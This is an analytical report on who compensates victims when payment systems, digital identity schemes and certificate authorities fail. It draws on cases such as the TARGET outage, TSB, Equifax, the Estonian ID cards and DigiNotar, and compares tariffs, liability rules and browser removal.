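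Extending the day was probably the right decision, since it got most payments through before Friday, a payday for many people. But it also reduced what the central banks might owe, and some payments still settled too late for banks to process them in time on Friday, so people in Greece and Austria had to wait. In the Banque de France's *Consultation sur l’heure limite de report des cut-off* (2025), the central banks acknowledged that long extensions may not work, because banks can struggle to keep their own systems open or to reinvest money that arrives late at night. They are considering telling banks, at some point in a long outage, to prepare to finish the day in the emergency channel. More of the remaining orders would then probably miss the business day and qualify for the tariff.

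The scheme does not cover malfunctions caused by external events beyond the central banks' reasonable control, or by the acts or omissions of third parties, unless the Governing Council decides otherwise. The vendor of the storage system called the double failure unprecedented and later issued updates to fix the weakness. The central banks could argue that the vendor had supplied a faulty product. They had already blamed an outside vendor for an outage in October 2020, as FinTech Futures' *ECB blames Target2 outage on third-party vendor* reported.

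The argument for paying seems stronger. The central banks chose and ran the equipment, and their mistaken diagnosis prolonged the outage. Almost every part of a modern payment system comes from a supplier, so if any faulty component counted as the act of a third party, the scheme would cover very little. However, the Governing Council, which is responsible for TARGET, also decides whether the exclusion applies, and a bank that disagrees has to go to court.

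There seems to be no public record of what compensation, if any, the central banks offered. The ECB's account of the incident lists improvements in monitoring, backup procedures, decision-making and communication, but does not mention compensation. The Banque de France (2025) lists its notices to T2 participants up to July 2025, including the one about the October outage, but none of the titles refers to claims for February. Banks could still have claimed without an invitation.

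Regulators did spare firms one loss, the cash penalty they normally pay for failing to complete a securities trade on time. ESMA (2025), the EU's financial markets regulator, announced that national authorities did not expect these penalties to be charged for 27 and 28 February. Firms therefore did not have to prove this loss or wait to be reimbursed.

Shorter outages are even less likely to lead to compensation. T2 stopped for about 40 minutes early on 6 July 2026 after a faulty software update, a week after a similar incident, according to The Paypers' *ECB payment system hit by second outage in a week* (2026). The tariff does not cover payments that settled an hour or two late on the same day.

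### India: 100 rupees a day

In India, banks must reverse failed payments by a deadline and pay the customer ₹100, roughly €1, directly for each day they are late. The Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, issued this rule in September 2019. It covers any failure that is not the customer's fault, including broken communication links.

The deadline depends on the type of payment. If a transfer through UPI, the country's main instant-payment system, leaves the sender's account but never reaches the recipient, the money must be back by the end of the next day. The limit is five days for a failed card payment in a shop or a cash machine that debits an account without dispensing cash. If a ₹2,000 UPI transfer fails on Monday and the money returns on Friday, the bank is three days late and owes ₹300, which it must pay without waiting for a complaint.

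This design avoids several of TARGET's problems. The customer does not have to file a form for a tiny sum, and the operator cannot avoid paying by extending its business day. The daily charge also gives banks a reason to automate reversals. Because the charge is the same for every payment, it matters most for small ones. Compensation of ₹300 is 15% of a ₹2,000 transfer but only 0.3% of a ₹100,000 one.

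The rule covers money that leaves one account without reaching the other, but not the loss of the service. When UPI had problems on 12 April 2025, many payments were declined. Because the money never left the customers' accounts, a shopkeeper who lost a morning's sales could not claim ₹100 in compensation or the value of the sales.

### TSB: paying for actual losses

No compensation tariff applied when the British bank TSB's computer system failed in 2018. The bank moved its 5.2 million customers to a new system in April, and it failed almost at once. Customers could not log in or make payments, some saw other people's accounts, and fraudsters took advantage of the confusion. TSB did not return to normal until December.

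TSB waived some charges and compensated customers according to what had happened to them. It received 225,492 complaints in the first year and eventually paid £32.7 million in redress, about £145 per complaint. Unlike the TARGET scheme, TSB's approach could cover a customer's actual losses as well as distress and inconvenience, but staff had to examine complaints individually while the bank was still repairing its systems.

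TSB put the total cost of the failure in 2018 at £330.2 million, including compensation, fraud losses, extra staff and lost income. In December 2022, the UK's two main financial regulators fined it a further £48.65 million. The fine was more than customers had received in redress, and none of it went to them. Sabadell, the Spanish bank that owned TSB, also owned the supplier that built and ran the new system, so its shareholders bore most of the cost whichever company paid.

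The regulators held TSB responsible for failing to manage the risks of outsourcing, despite the supplier's role. In 2023 one of them also fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for his part in overseeing the supplier. A similar approach to TARGET would make the central banks responsible for failures by their storage vendor.

A tariff would have paid TSB's customers sooner, but the amount would have been hard to set. Dividing the £32.7 million among all 5.2 million customers would have given each about £6.30, too little to help someone who lost their savings to a fraudster. A flat £50 each would have cost £260 million, and much of it would have gone to people who had barely noticed the problem. A small automatic payment would work better if customers could still claim for larger losses afterwards, but a bank that accepts TARGET's €50 waives the right to claim more.

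## Identity schemes: liability split between the state, the issuer and the operator

A digital identity check can involve several organisations: one keeps the population register, another issues the card or app, and a third runs the computers that confirm a login. Unlike TSB's customers, who knew which bank to complain to, the victim of a failed check may not know which organisation made the mistake.

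Article 11 of *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014), usually known as eIDAS, splits liability by role, so each organisation pays only for failures in its own duties. The article covers national identity schemes that a government has notified to the European Commission so that public services in other member states will recognise them.

### Who answers for what

| Who is liable | Duty | Example of a failure |
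| --- | --- | --- |
| The member state | Link the identity data to the right person at the time of issue | A clerk merges the records of two people with the same name |
| The member state | Keep the online check available to relying parties in other member states | The service is down for a week |
| The issuer of the card or app | Make sure the ID goes to the person whose data it carries | The issuer activates an app for someone with a stolen passport |
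| The operator of the online check | Run the check correctly | The check accepts a card that its owner has cancelled |

One body can hold several of these roles. A state that issues its own cards and runs the check itself is the only possible defendant.

Anyone who suffers damage can claim, with or without a contract, and there is no liability cap. But the defendant must have acted intentionally or negligently, and the failure must have occurred in a cross-border transaction. National liability rules govern everything else, including which losses can be compensated. Claimants will normally have to prove fault, because Article 11 does not reverse the burden of proof the way the regulation does for some certificate providers.

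### A loan in someone else's name

Suppose an impostor obtains a Portuguese digital ID in the name of Marta, who lives in Lisbon, and uses it to borrow €20,000 from a Spanish bank. The impostor then disappears.

The bank has lost €20,000 and must work out whom to sue. If the Portuguese register attached Marta's data to the impostor, the claim is against the state. If the register was right but the issuer activated the app for the wrong person, the claim is against the issuer. If Marta had reported her ID stolen and the online check still approved it, the claim is against the operator of that check. The bank must then prove that the party it sues was careless and that this led to the loan.

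The three possible defendants hold most of the evidence, and each has a reason to blame the others. The bank could sue all three, but in many European countries it would have to pay the legal costs of those it wrongly accused. A defendant can also argue that the bank ignored other warning signs, because Article 11 leaves in place national rules on the bank's own responsibility.

Marta generally won't owe the money, since she never agreed to the loan, but she may have to convince the bank of that. She might also spend €1,500 on a lawyer and be refused a mortgage because of the unpaid debt on her credit record. To recover these losses under Article 11, she has to prove the same breach and carelessness that the bank would, for a much smaller sum, and persuade a court that her losses count. For most people in her position, a lawsuit would not be worth the cost.

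If the impostor's forged passport would have fooled a careful official, nobody was negligent and neither victim has a claim. The bank bears the loss on the loan, and Marta bears her own costs. If the bank had been Portuguese, Article 11 would not have applied, and both would have had to rely on Portuguese law.

The same rules would apply to a systemic failure. If a flaw in the issuer's software let impostors take out 10,000 such loans, victims could recover €200 million from the issuer, provided someone proved negligence and the issuer could pay. The first successful case would make the breach easier to prove in the others, but each victim would still have to show their own loss.

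### The European wallet

A 2024 revision requires every member state to provide a European Digital Identity Wallet, which lets people store identity data and official documents and show them to public offices and companies. The deadline is late December 2026, according to Wikwiand's *EU Digital Identity Wallet*.

The revision extends Article 11 to the wallet, with whatever changes are necessary. This is awkward because Article 11 imposes liability for breaches of duties in Article 7, from which the revision exempts wallets. Courts will probably look for equivalent duties in the wallet rules, because otherwise the extension would have almost no effect. These could include the requirements that the identity data in a wallet uniquely represent its holder and that states provide a free way to check that a wallet is genuine. The wording of Article 11 suggests that a wallet claim must also involve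 a cross-border transaction, but this is unclear.

Under the wallet rules, a relying party such as the Spanish bank is responsible for carrying out the procedure that authenticates and validates the data it requests. If the bank had skipped part of that procedure, it would find it harder to blame anyone else for the loan.

After a security breach that makes wallets unreliable, the state must suspend them without undue delay and tell the people affected. If it cannot fix the problem within three months, it must withdraw them. This should limit further fraud, but it also locks out honest users, and the wallet rules provide no compensation for the time without access. Instead, the regulation makes wallet use voluntary and requires that other ways of proving identity remain available.

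### Aadhaar: a right to complain about some offences

India's Aadhaar law deals mainly with access and punishment. Under the original 2016 Act, a court could consider an offence only if the authority that runs Aadhaar, or someone it had authorised, made the complaint. A 2019 amendment let individuals complain too, but only about certain offences (Indian Kanoon, *Section 47 in The Aadhaar Act, 2016*, 2016).

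Those offences include impersonation and disclosing identity information, but not breaking into the central database or tampering with its contents, which SupremeToday AI lists as separate offences. Break-ins and tampering are the most likely to affect many people at once, but victims still depend on the authority to start a case for them, even if its own poor security let the attacker in. A conviction would punish the attacker but would not necessarily compensate anyone.

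When the system wrongly refuses someone, there is usually no offence for them to report. UIDAI's *Aadhaar Act 2016* (2016) defines authentication as a check against the information in the central database. If a labourer's fingerprints have worn down since enrolment, the check can fail without anyone breaking the law.

The Act deals with this mainly by protecting access to services. Under the 2019 amendment, as published in The Gazette of India, a child must not lose a subsidy or benefit because authentication fails. If authentication fails for anyone else because of illness, old age or a technical fault, the office or company running the check must offer another way to prove identity. The Act also shields the authority from lawsuits over anything it does in good faith.

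Another way to prove identity helps someone who needs food that day more than a compensation claim does, but only if the official at the counter offers it. Unlike India's rule on failed bank payments, the Aadhaar Act sets no daily charge when a false "no match" delays a welfare payment.

### Australia: protection for providers that follow the rules

Australia deals with claims between businesses in much more detail. The Australian Government's *Digital ID Act 2024* (2024) set up a national system in which accredited providers check identities for government services and companies. The Act creates a contract between each provider and every other participant, even if they have never signed anything, in which the provider promises to follow the Act's rules when verifying identities. If the provider breaks those rules, another participant that loses money as a result can ask a federal court for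 compensation.

A provider has a defence against such a claim if it followed the rules in good faith, or if the rule it broke had nothing to do with the loss. It has to produce some evidence for this, so it has a strong reason to keep good records. The law firm Ashurst, commenting on the draft law, said that being able to demonstrate compliance could determine whether a provider has immunity or faces significant liability.

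An Australian bank that lent to an impostor would have an easier case than the Spanish bank, because it would have to prove that the provider broke a rule but not that the provider was careless. In both systems, a provider that followed an inadequate standard is probably not liable. In the EU, technical standards define the duties to link an ID to the right person.

A provider does not breach the Australian contract merely by being offline for longer than its target allows, because the contract excludes service levels, the targets for availability and performance. Under Article 11, by contrast, a state can be liable for negligently failing to keep cross-border checks available.

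The Act lets the government limit the kinds and amount of loss that participants can recover. As of November 2025, the Australian Government's *Digital ID Rules 2024* had no chapter setting such limits. The regulator can also order a provider to insure against claims under the contract.

None of this gives Marta's Australian counterpart a claim, because she is not a party to the contract. She would have to sue under the general law. The good-faith defence would not stop her, because it blocks only claims by other participants, but courts are reluctant to compensate pure economic loss.

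The Act offers individuals a redress framework. After a cyberattack or identity fraud, a provider must try to notify the people affected and direct them to help. If an incident leaves someone unable to use their digital ID and the provider cannot fix the problem, it must refer the case to the System Administrator, the chief executive of the welfare agency Centrelink. If the person complained, the provider must refer the case within 28 days of the complaint.

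Until 2026 the administrator could only recommend a solution, such as an explanation or an apology. In March 2026 the Australian Government published a draft of its *Digital ID Amendment (Redress Framework) Rules 2026*. Under the draft, the administrator could order a provider to apologise, but could only recommend that it pay the person. The provider could add that the apology was not an admission of fault. The final rules took effect on 15 June.

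Even the recommended payment was narrow. The Department of Finance's *Digital ID Amendment (Redress Framework) Rules 2026 consultation* (2026) describes it as redress for people who could not use their digital ID because of a technical issue arising from fraud or a cyberattack. Someone who could still log in would not qualify, even if an impostor had used their identity.

The number of people exposed to these gaps is growing. Gliddon (2026), in *Private sector to participate in government Digital ID scheme from December*, reports more than 113 million identity-verified transactions in the year to April 2026, up from 36.5 million the year before. The government planned to admit private providers from 1 December 2026, but not for services where fraud could seriously damage people's finances.

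### Estonia: 750,000 cards with a weak chip

In 2017 Estonia learned that the chips in about 750,000 of its identity cards had a security flaw. Each card proves its holder's identity with a secret key, and the flaw made it possible, though expensive, to calculate that key from public information. Infineon supplied the chips to Gemalto, which made the cards.

Most holders could keep their cards and update the keys. According to ERR News' *ID card crisis cost Information System Authority €1 million*, the state's information authority spent €1,115,616 on the problem and asked the government to cover the cost. The money paid for software development, publicity, a helpline and extra staff. It came to about €1.50 per card, not counting the time holders spent on updates or costs to the police, who issue the cards.

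The police also found that Gemalto had generated some keys outside the cards' chips, so someone could have kept a copy. The state replaced those cards under warranty unless they were close to expiry, according to ID.ee's *The PBGB will replace nearly 12,500 ID-cards*.

The state's demands on Gemalto varied widely. At one point the police wanted €20 million. During settlement talks in 2018, Postimees' *Cyber lollygagging cost the state millions* reported that the company would probably agree to pay about €1 million. The police then sued for €152 million over the keys generated outside the chips, according to ERR News' *Police claim €152 million from ID card producer Gemalto*. They also sought about €300,000 because the company had not told them about the chip flaw, according to ERR News' *PPA seeking €300,000 from Gemalto*. In ERR News' *Gemalto*, the company called the €152 million claim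 disproportionate. These demands and predictions do not show what the company eventually paid.

Both court claims were largely for contractual penalties, which are sums the parties agree in advance for a breach. A customer can claim them without proving its exact loss, which is useful when a flaw has exposed people to fraud but nobody can show that an identity was stolen. But the contract was with the state, so any penalty would go to the state.

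There is no sign that cardholders received any money. Article 11 would have been little help to them, because it covers only actual damage in cross-border transactions and does not name component suppliers among the liable parties. A cardholder would have had to show that the state, the issuer or the operator was careless, even though none of them had designed the chip where the mistake originated.

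Gemalto lost the work only temporarily. Thales, which bought the company in 2019, is supplying Estonia's new cards under an eight-year agreement, according to Biometric Update's *Thales develops upgradeable eID for Estonia*. Officials say they can upgrade the cards' security technology without replacing the cards, which should make a similar flaw cheaper to fix.

### Equifax: $125 becomes a few dollars

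Equifax is an American credit bureau that collects records of people's borrowing, which lenders use to assess applicants and help confirm their identities. In 2017 hackers stole data on about 147 million people, most of whom had never chosen to deal with the company.

In 2019 Equifax agreed to a settlement with a restitution fund of up to $425 million. Victims could have free credit monitoring, which alerts people to new activity on their credit records, or up to $125 in cash if they already had monitoring. They could also claim up to $20,000 for losses and time, according to *Facts you can use about Equifax settlement*, a notice from the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator. The notice warned that the cash payment could be well below $125.

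The settlement reserved only $31 million for the cash option. At $125 each, that was enough for 248,000 of the 147 million people affected, or less than 0.2%. Many more applied, so everyone's payment shrank.

The first payments went out in December 2022, five years after the breach. There seems to be no official average, but the available reports agree that most payments were small. KrebsOnSecurity (2022) estimated that most people probably received less than $10. Proteus-Cyber's *I Got A Measly $14.90 From Equifax's Data Breach Settlement* relays reports of payments as low as $2.64 and suggests that about $5.20 was the most common amount. Doctor of Credit's *(Update) The Famous Equifax Class Action Settlement Pays Out $5-$40 Per Person* gives a higher range. A typical first payment was therefore probably less than a tenth of the advertised maximum.

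Some people received more later. Equifax's *Settlement Claims Administrator Sending Final Payments* announced a last round that would bring the total for cash, expenses and lost time to about $70 million, which is a sixth of the fund, or 48 cents for each person affected. The fund also paid for credit monitoring, so these figures understate what victims received, although monitoring is worth little to someone who already has it.

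In principle, people with larger losses had a better option, because they could claim $25 an hour for up to 20 hours. But time claims had their own $31 million limit, again with proportional cuts above it. According to the Equifax Data Breach Settlement website, only claims for more than ten hours required evidence of misuse. For those claims, the victim also had to show that the misuse was "fairly traceable" to this breach, which can be difficult for someone whose data has also been stolen elsewhere.

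A fixed payment is dependable only if the fund is large enough to cover the claims. Like the Mastercard settlement, the Equifax cash option relied on most people not claiming, but far more people applied than the fund could pay in full.

### Whether operators need protection

Supporters of limited liability argue that nobody would otherwise run an identity scheme for a low fee. Suppose an operator charges a bank 20 cents per check, and the bank lends €20,000 after one of them. If the check was wrong and the operator had to cover the loan, it would lose the revenue from 100,000 checks. It would have to raise its price, refuse to support large loans or leave the market. A wallet provider is even less able to cover such a loss because people use the wallet for free.

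The bank is also better placed to manage the risk. It knows how much it is lending, can ask for more evidence before a large loan and earns interest for taking risks. So there is a good case for Australia's rule that providers do not have to compensate the bank if they followed the rules.

It is less clear that schemes would disappear without such protection. Governments run many of them as public services and do not depend on the fees. EU member states have kept notifying schemes under Article 11 even though it has no cap, but that may be because claims are so hard to win.

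The case for protection is much weaker when the claim comes from an individual. Marta did not choose the Portuguese identity scheme over a safer one, and she could not have avoided the fraud by staying out of it, because the impostor could have enrolled in her name. The rule that nobody has to use a wallet does not help her either. People had no choice about being in Equifax's files, and Indians who need Aadhaar for welfare payments have very little choice about enrolling.

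From about the end of 2027, larger private firms that the law requires to use strong online identification, including many banks, will have to accept the European wallet as proof of identity if a customer asks to use it. Banks will still be able to decide how much to lend.

Operators could keep their protection against claims by banks while individuals received a modest payment without proving who was careless. A levy of one Australian cent on each of the 113 million transactions would have raised A$1.13 million in a year, enough to pay A$1,000 each to 1,130 people. That might cover ordinary mistakes. But if one flaw harmed 100,000 people, paying each of them the same amount would cost A$100 million, or about 88 years of the levy.

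## Certificate authorities: capped warranties, presumed fault and removal from browsers

Like identity schemes, certificate authorities charge little for a check on which strangers may risk a lot of money. For the cheapest certificates, an applicant may only have to answer an email to show that it controls the web address. For an extended-validation (EV) certificate, the authority also checks that a legally registered organisation is behind the website. A bank can't protect itself from impersonation by paying for a better authority, because browsers accept any trusted authority's certificate for any address and an attacker can target the weakest one.

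### What a certificate warranty covers

Many authorities sell certificates with a warranty, a promise to reimburse people who lose money because of a bad certificate. The website owner buys the certificate, but the payment would go to the relying party, in this case a visitor to the site.

SSL.com's *Relying Party Warranty* covers only one kind of loss, a fraudulent credit card charge by the holder of the certificate. It also sets several conditions:

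- SSL.com must have broken its own published procedures when it issued the certificate, and its negligence must have directly caused the loss.
- The visitor must have verified the certificate, and must have read and accepted three legal documents before typing in a card number.
- The visitor must dispute the charge with the card company. SSL.com deducts anything the card company refunds.

Card companies usually refund fraudulent charges, so even a visitor who had read all three documents would rarely have much left to claim.

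Viking Cloud's (2022) terms are stricter. The company pays only if it was grossly negligent, victims must claim within 90 days of the transaction, and purchases of more than $10,000 do not qualify. It pays at most $1,000 per incident, and all of a person's claims about the same website owner count as one incident. Nobody can therefore get more than $1,000 for one certificate. The most prominent limits in the terms are $10,000 per person and $500,000 per EV certificate, but the $10,000 limit seems to have no effect.

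Both warranties cover only fraudulent charges by the certificate's holder, but they exclude losses caused even partly by the holder's illegal acts. Such a charge would normally be illegal, so the exclusion, read literally, cancels the coverage. A court would probably avoid that reading, but a victim might have to sue to find out.

These terms are written for cases in which a crook applies for a certificate and gets past careless staff. They fit a takeover badly, because a hacker who creates a false certificate for a bank's website is not the customer named in it. Both warranties also exclude losses caused by people who misuse an internet provider's services, and doing so is one way to send visitors to a fake site.

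The cap per certificate matters most when there are many victims. Suppose 10,000 people each lose $500 at a fake shop with an EV certificate from Viking Cloud. Their losses total $5 million, but the warranty would pay at most $500,000. SSL.com also sets a limit for each certificate and pays claims in the order they arrive, so it could pay early claimants in full and have nothing left for later ones.

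In early 2018 the security researcher Scott Helme asked publicly for evidence that any certificate authority had ever paid a warranty claim, and he found no documented case. He thought this unsurprising, because a visitor who sees a normal padlock has no reason to suspect the certificate, and proving an attack would take a copy of the certificate and a record of the internet traffic. DigiCert, a certificate authority, also expected visitors to check that nobody had cancelled any certificate in the chain linking the website to a trusted authority, a check that took Helme several typed commands for one certificate.

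He also pointed out that a website owner gains nothing from the warranty. If a criminal obtains a false certificate for the owner's site from another authority, only that authority's warranty could apply, so an honest shop that pays extra for a warranty is in effect insuring its customers against fraud by the shop itself.

### Two votes on insurance and liability

The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of authorities and browser makers, writes common rules for certificates. It requires authorities that issue extended validation (EV) certificates to carry $2 million of general liability insurance and $5 million of professional liability insurance. An authority with at least $500 million in liquid assets can insure itself, provided those assets cover its short-term debts.

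In 2014 Kirk Hall of the security company Trend Micro proposed that certificate authorities should have to carry only the insurance that local law requires. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot 121* gives his reasons. General liability insurance covers accidents such as a fall in the office. Professional liability insurance is more relevant, but it protects the authority, and its legal costs typically come out of the same $5 million, so fighting victims' claims could use up the whole sum.

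Hall also argued that the insurance was a waste of money for small authorities, which paid at least $25,000 a year for it. A former general counsel of VeriSign, once a leading authority, had said that the company faced no claim for damages over a certificate during the counsel's ten years there. Some people defended the requirement as a sign that an authority was serious, but Hall replied that proof of car insurance would show that just as well.

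He was probably right that the insurance would not reach victims. The lack of claims is weaker evidence, because certificates could have caused losses that nobody claimed for. Few people would sue an authority that can limit its liability to $2,000 or to nothing, even if they could work out that a certificate was to blame.

Authorities could cap their liability at as little as $2,000 per person for each EV certificate, and at $0 for ordinary ones. Hall's next proposal, the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot 141* (2015), would have raised the lowest permitted caps to $10,000 for EV certificates, $5,000 for other certificates that name an organisation, and $2,000 for those that verify only the web address. It would also have dropped the insurance requirement.

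| | Ballot 121 (2014) | Ballot 141 (2015) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Insurance | Only what local law requires | None required |
| Lowest permitted liability cap | No change | $2,000 to $10,000, depending on the certificate |
| Authorities, for and against | 11–4 | 8–10 |
| Browser makers, for and against | 0–1 | 3–2 |
| Result | Failed | Failed |

To pass, a proposal needed two-thirds of the votes cast by authorities and more than half of those cast by browser makers. In 2014 Mozilla, which makes Firefox, cast the only browser vote and so blocked a change that most authorities wanted. In 2015 the authorities rejected a proposal for higher liability. Symantec voted against it, although one of the company's employees had endorsed the proposal.

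The CA/Browser Forum's *Guidelines for the Issuance and Management of Extended Validation Certificates* (2026), dated 13 August, keep both the insurance requirement and the $2,000 minimum. The minimum only stops an authority from setting a lower cap on "legally recognized and provable claims". It does not guarantee payment, because a visitor still needs a legal basis for the claim, and courts in many countries are reluctant to compensate pure economic loss.

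There may also be too little money to pay everyone. Before legal costs, $5 million of insurance would cover 2,500 claims of $2,000. Bowen (2017), in *Change in liability for EV certificates*, drafted a rule that would have let an authority limit its total liability to the same $5 million a year, and to $100,000 per certificate. This would have made the risk easier to insure, but 1,000 victims of one bad certificate might have received only $100 each. The 2026 guidelines contain no such limit on total liability.

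### Presumed fault in European law

In the EU, certificate authorities cannot set all of their liability through their own terms. Article 13 of eIDAS, the EU regulation on electronic identification and trust services, applies to "trust service providers", which include authorities that issue website certificates. A provider is liable to anyone it harms by intentionally or negligently breaching its duties under the regulation. The victim does not need a contract with the provider, and the article sets no overall liability cap.

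The burden of proof depends on whether the provider is qualified, meaning officially approved to offer services with special legal standing, such as electronic signatures that count as handwritten ones. The law presumes that a qualified provider was at fault unless it proves otherwise. Anyone who sues a provider without that approval must prove fault.

Suppose a certificate authority wrongly gives an impostor a certificate, a customer loses €3,000 on the impostor's website, and the authority cannot find any record of its checks. If the authority is a qualified provider, it will struggle to show that its staff were careful and will probably lose. Otherwise, the customer will struggle to show that the staff were careless. Either way, the customer must still prove that the authority broke a duty and that the breach caused the loss.

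Better Regulation's *Article 13 Liability and burden of proof* (2024) reproduces the current text, which expressly gives victims a right to seek compensation for non-material damage as well. That could include distress over a loss of privacy, so the right is useful when an attacker reads people's email but does not take their money.

The European Commission's 2012 draft would have presumed fault for every provider. Arnbak and van Eijk thought this might improve security and record-keeping, but warned that no single company could pay for all the damage one break-in might cause. They also noted that an authority often does not know what a website will use its certificate for, and that large authorities could get insurance more easily than small ones. They preferred to spread liability among authorities, website owners and browser makers. The final version of Article 13 covers only providers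 and presumes fault only for qualified ones.

A provider can narrow its liability further by telling customers in advance about limits on the use of its service. If other people can also recognise those limits, the provider is not liable for damage from use beyond them. For example, if a certificate is marked as suitable only for transactions of up to €10,000, a company that relied on it for a €50,000 contract would probably get nothing, whereas under a €10,000 liability cap it would still get €10,000.

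That may be fair between companies that exchange signed contracts and can look for a limit, but visitors to a website normally see only that their browser has accepted the certificate. A limit in a document on the authority's website should not count as recognisable to them, though the article does not settle this.

A change of wording has also made it unclear whether providers in the EU can still rely on the limits they announce. The United Kingdom kept its own version of *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) after leaving the EU. In that version, liability applies "without prejudice to" the rule on announced limits, so the limits prevail. In the current EU version, it applies "notwithstanding" that rule, which could mean that victims can recover even when a provider has announced a limit. A court might well reject that reading, because it would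 leave the rule with almost no purpose. No well-known judgment has resolved the question or shown how much a web user could recover under Article 13.

### DigiNotar: the break-in

The strongest sanction against an authority comes from browser makers, who can remove it from their list of trusted authorities. Their browsers then warn visitors away from every website that uses its certificates, so website owners have little reason to buy them. Browser makers did this in 2011 to DigiNotar, a Dutch authority from which hackers had obtained false certificates for google.com.

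DigiNotar had an annual budget of only a few million dollars, but the Dutch government used its certificates for tax and other public services. Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012), in *Black Tulip*, reconstructed the break-in for the security firm Fox-IT:

- On 17 June, hackers got into DigiNotar's public web servers.
- On 1 July, they reached the part of the network that held the machines for issuing certificates.
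- On 10 July, they created their first false certificate. Fox-IT later identified 531, and there may have been more.
- On 19 July, DigiNotar detected the break-in. It cancelled the false certificates it knew about and hired a security company, but did not tell the public.
- On 28 August, a false Google certificate that DigiNotar had missed appeared online.

By then attackers had been using that certificate for weeks to intercept connections to Google. They probably corrupted the directory that translates web addresses into computers' numerical addresses, so that people who typed in Google's address reached a fake site. The false certificate made the site look genuine, which let the attackers collect passwords and read private messages.

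Fox-IT could estimate the number of victims because many browsers check with the authority that a certificate is still valid. DigiNotar had logged these checks from 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. The estimate is rough because several people can share an address, one person can use several, and some older browsers did not make the check. Arnbak and van Eijk report that some experts feared for the lives of Iranian activists, though nobody has confirmed that the attack led to any deaths.

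DigiNotar had passed its regular audits even though it had not updated its server software, it had no antivirus protection, and one weak password gave access to all its certificate servers.

Browser makers began to block DigiNotar within days. On the night of 2 September, the Dutch interior minister announced on television that the government was taking over the company's operations. According to SCL's *The DigiNotar Case* (2013), the government also persuaded Microsoft to delay its update for the Netherlands so that public services could keep working while they changed certificates. Dutch users therefore kept trusting certificates that might have been false.

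On 14 September, the telecoms regulator ended DigiNotar's registration as a provider of qualified certificates. A court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September, 23 days after the false Google certificate appeared online.

### DigiNotar: who paid

There is no sign that anyone compensated the people in Iran. VASCO, the American company that owned DigiNotar, reported in its annual filing for 2012 (*10-K*) that it had received no significant claims related to the bankruptcy that year. Most of the victims probably did not know they had been exposed, and those who did would have had to pursue a bankrupt company in a foreign country.

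According to Hall's account in Ballot 121, DigiNotar's insurer refused all cover because the company had hidden the break-in for weeks and made the damage worse. The claims had apparently come from investors, so even if the insurer had paid, the money might not have gone to the victims. The bankruptcy trustee received the insurer's full policy file only in October 2012, more than a year after the collapse, according to *Vragen van het lid Gesthuizen* (Gesthuizen and Spies, 2012), a parliamentary question and the minister's answer.

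The Dutch state claimed €8.7 million from DigiNotar for new certificates and other costs. The trustee said there was no money to pay it, according to the Dutch technology news site Computable, so taxpayers probably bore most of that sum. The Dutch bar association had also used DigiNotar, and its crisis team thought its chance of compensation was almost nil, the legal news site Advocatie reported.

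VASCO had bought DigiNotar about five months before the break-in, and lost $6.1 million on the discontinued business in 2011. The sellers had guaranteed in the purchase contract that DigiNotar had taken reasonable steps to secure its systems. An Amsterdam court found that they had broken this guarantee, and that security experts had warned them about weaknesses in 2009. Computable reported that the court ordered the sellers to repay the purchase price with interest, and left VASCO's claim for lost profits to separate proceedings. Advocatie put the price at €3.7 million. The sellers were considering an appeal.

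The only party known to have won compensation in court was therefore the company that owned the failed authority, and it won because it had a contract. Today's Article 13 would have put the Iranian users in a stronger legal position. Fox-IT found that DigiNotar kept its logs on servers that the hackers controlled, and that someone had tampered with the logs. If the presumption of fault had applied, those gaps in the evidence would have counted against DigiNotar. But even if DigiNotar had still been worth €3.7 million and the users had received all of it, they would have got about €12 per internet address.

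### Removing a larger authority

DigiNotar was small enough for browser makers to remove at once. Comodo, which suffered a break-in the same year, reportedly had a fifth or even a quarter of the world market. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, calculated that cancelling just one of Comodo's signing certificates would force at least 85,000 websites to find replacements. Browser makers had to either cut off those websites or leave everyone exposed, which the group, quoted by Arnbak and van Eijk, called a "horrible choice". Comodo stayed in the browsers. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, suggested that authorities of that size might be too large to fail.

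Browser makers later managed to remove a very large authority, Symantec, by doing it slowly. In 2017 Google announced a plan to stop trusting Symantec's certificates, after finding that the company and its partners had issued some without proper checks. Chrome rejected the older ones from April 2018 and the rest from October, which gave website owners more than a year to replace them.

Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert in 2017 for about $950 million and a stake in DigiCert. It had paid about $1.28 billion for VeriSign's certificate business seven years earlier, so it may have lost money overall, depending on the value of the stake, but it did much better than DigiNotar's owner. DigiCert replaced the certificates for free, but website owners had to install them at their own expense.

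Google made removal easier for customers when it acted against Entrust in 2024. Entrust had repeatedly broken industry rules and been slow to correct its mistakes, but hackers had not taken it over. Chrome rejected only Entrust certificates issued after a cut-off date in November and accepted earlier ones until they expired, so customers did not have to change supplier until their next renewal. Entrust arranged to sell certificates from SSL.com instead, and in 2025 it sold its public certificate business to another authority, Sectigo.

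Google used a similar cut-off for Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary, and Chrome stopped accepting new certificates from them after July 2025. Their customers again bore the cost of switching. Switching might take an hour for a shop with one website but could be a large project for a bank with thousands of certificates.

Shorter certificate lifetimes make this kind of removal faster. SSL.com cut the life of its website certificates to 200 days in March 2026, so the last of them would expire less than seven months after a cut-off. But a cut-off is little use if hackers have taken over the authority. Fox-IT warned that false DigiNotar certificates might be indistinguishable from real ones, so browsers could not safely keep accepting any certificate the affected systems had issued. A takeover of one of the largest authorities could still leave browser makers with the choice they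 faced over Comodo.

### Whether removal works better than liability

Hall argued that the industry relied mainly on annual audits and the threat of removal to keep authorities competent. DigiNotar's record gives little reason to trust the audits, but removal has clear advantages over lawsuits. Browser makers can act within days and don't need to find a victim or calculate a loss. They can also punish an authority for breaking the rules before anyone is harmed, as they did with Entrust. An authority can insure against lawsuits, but insurance won't bring back the customers it loses if browsers stop accepting its certificates.

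The threat of removal is also credible. Of the 18 authorities that voted on Ballot 141 in 2015, at least five have since lost the trust of a major browser: WoSign, StartCom, Symantec, Entrust and Chunghwa Telecom. But the threat did not make those five follow the rules. Nobody can say whether liability would have worked better, because authorities have hardly ever had to pay damages.

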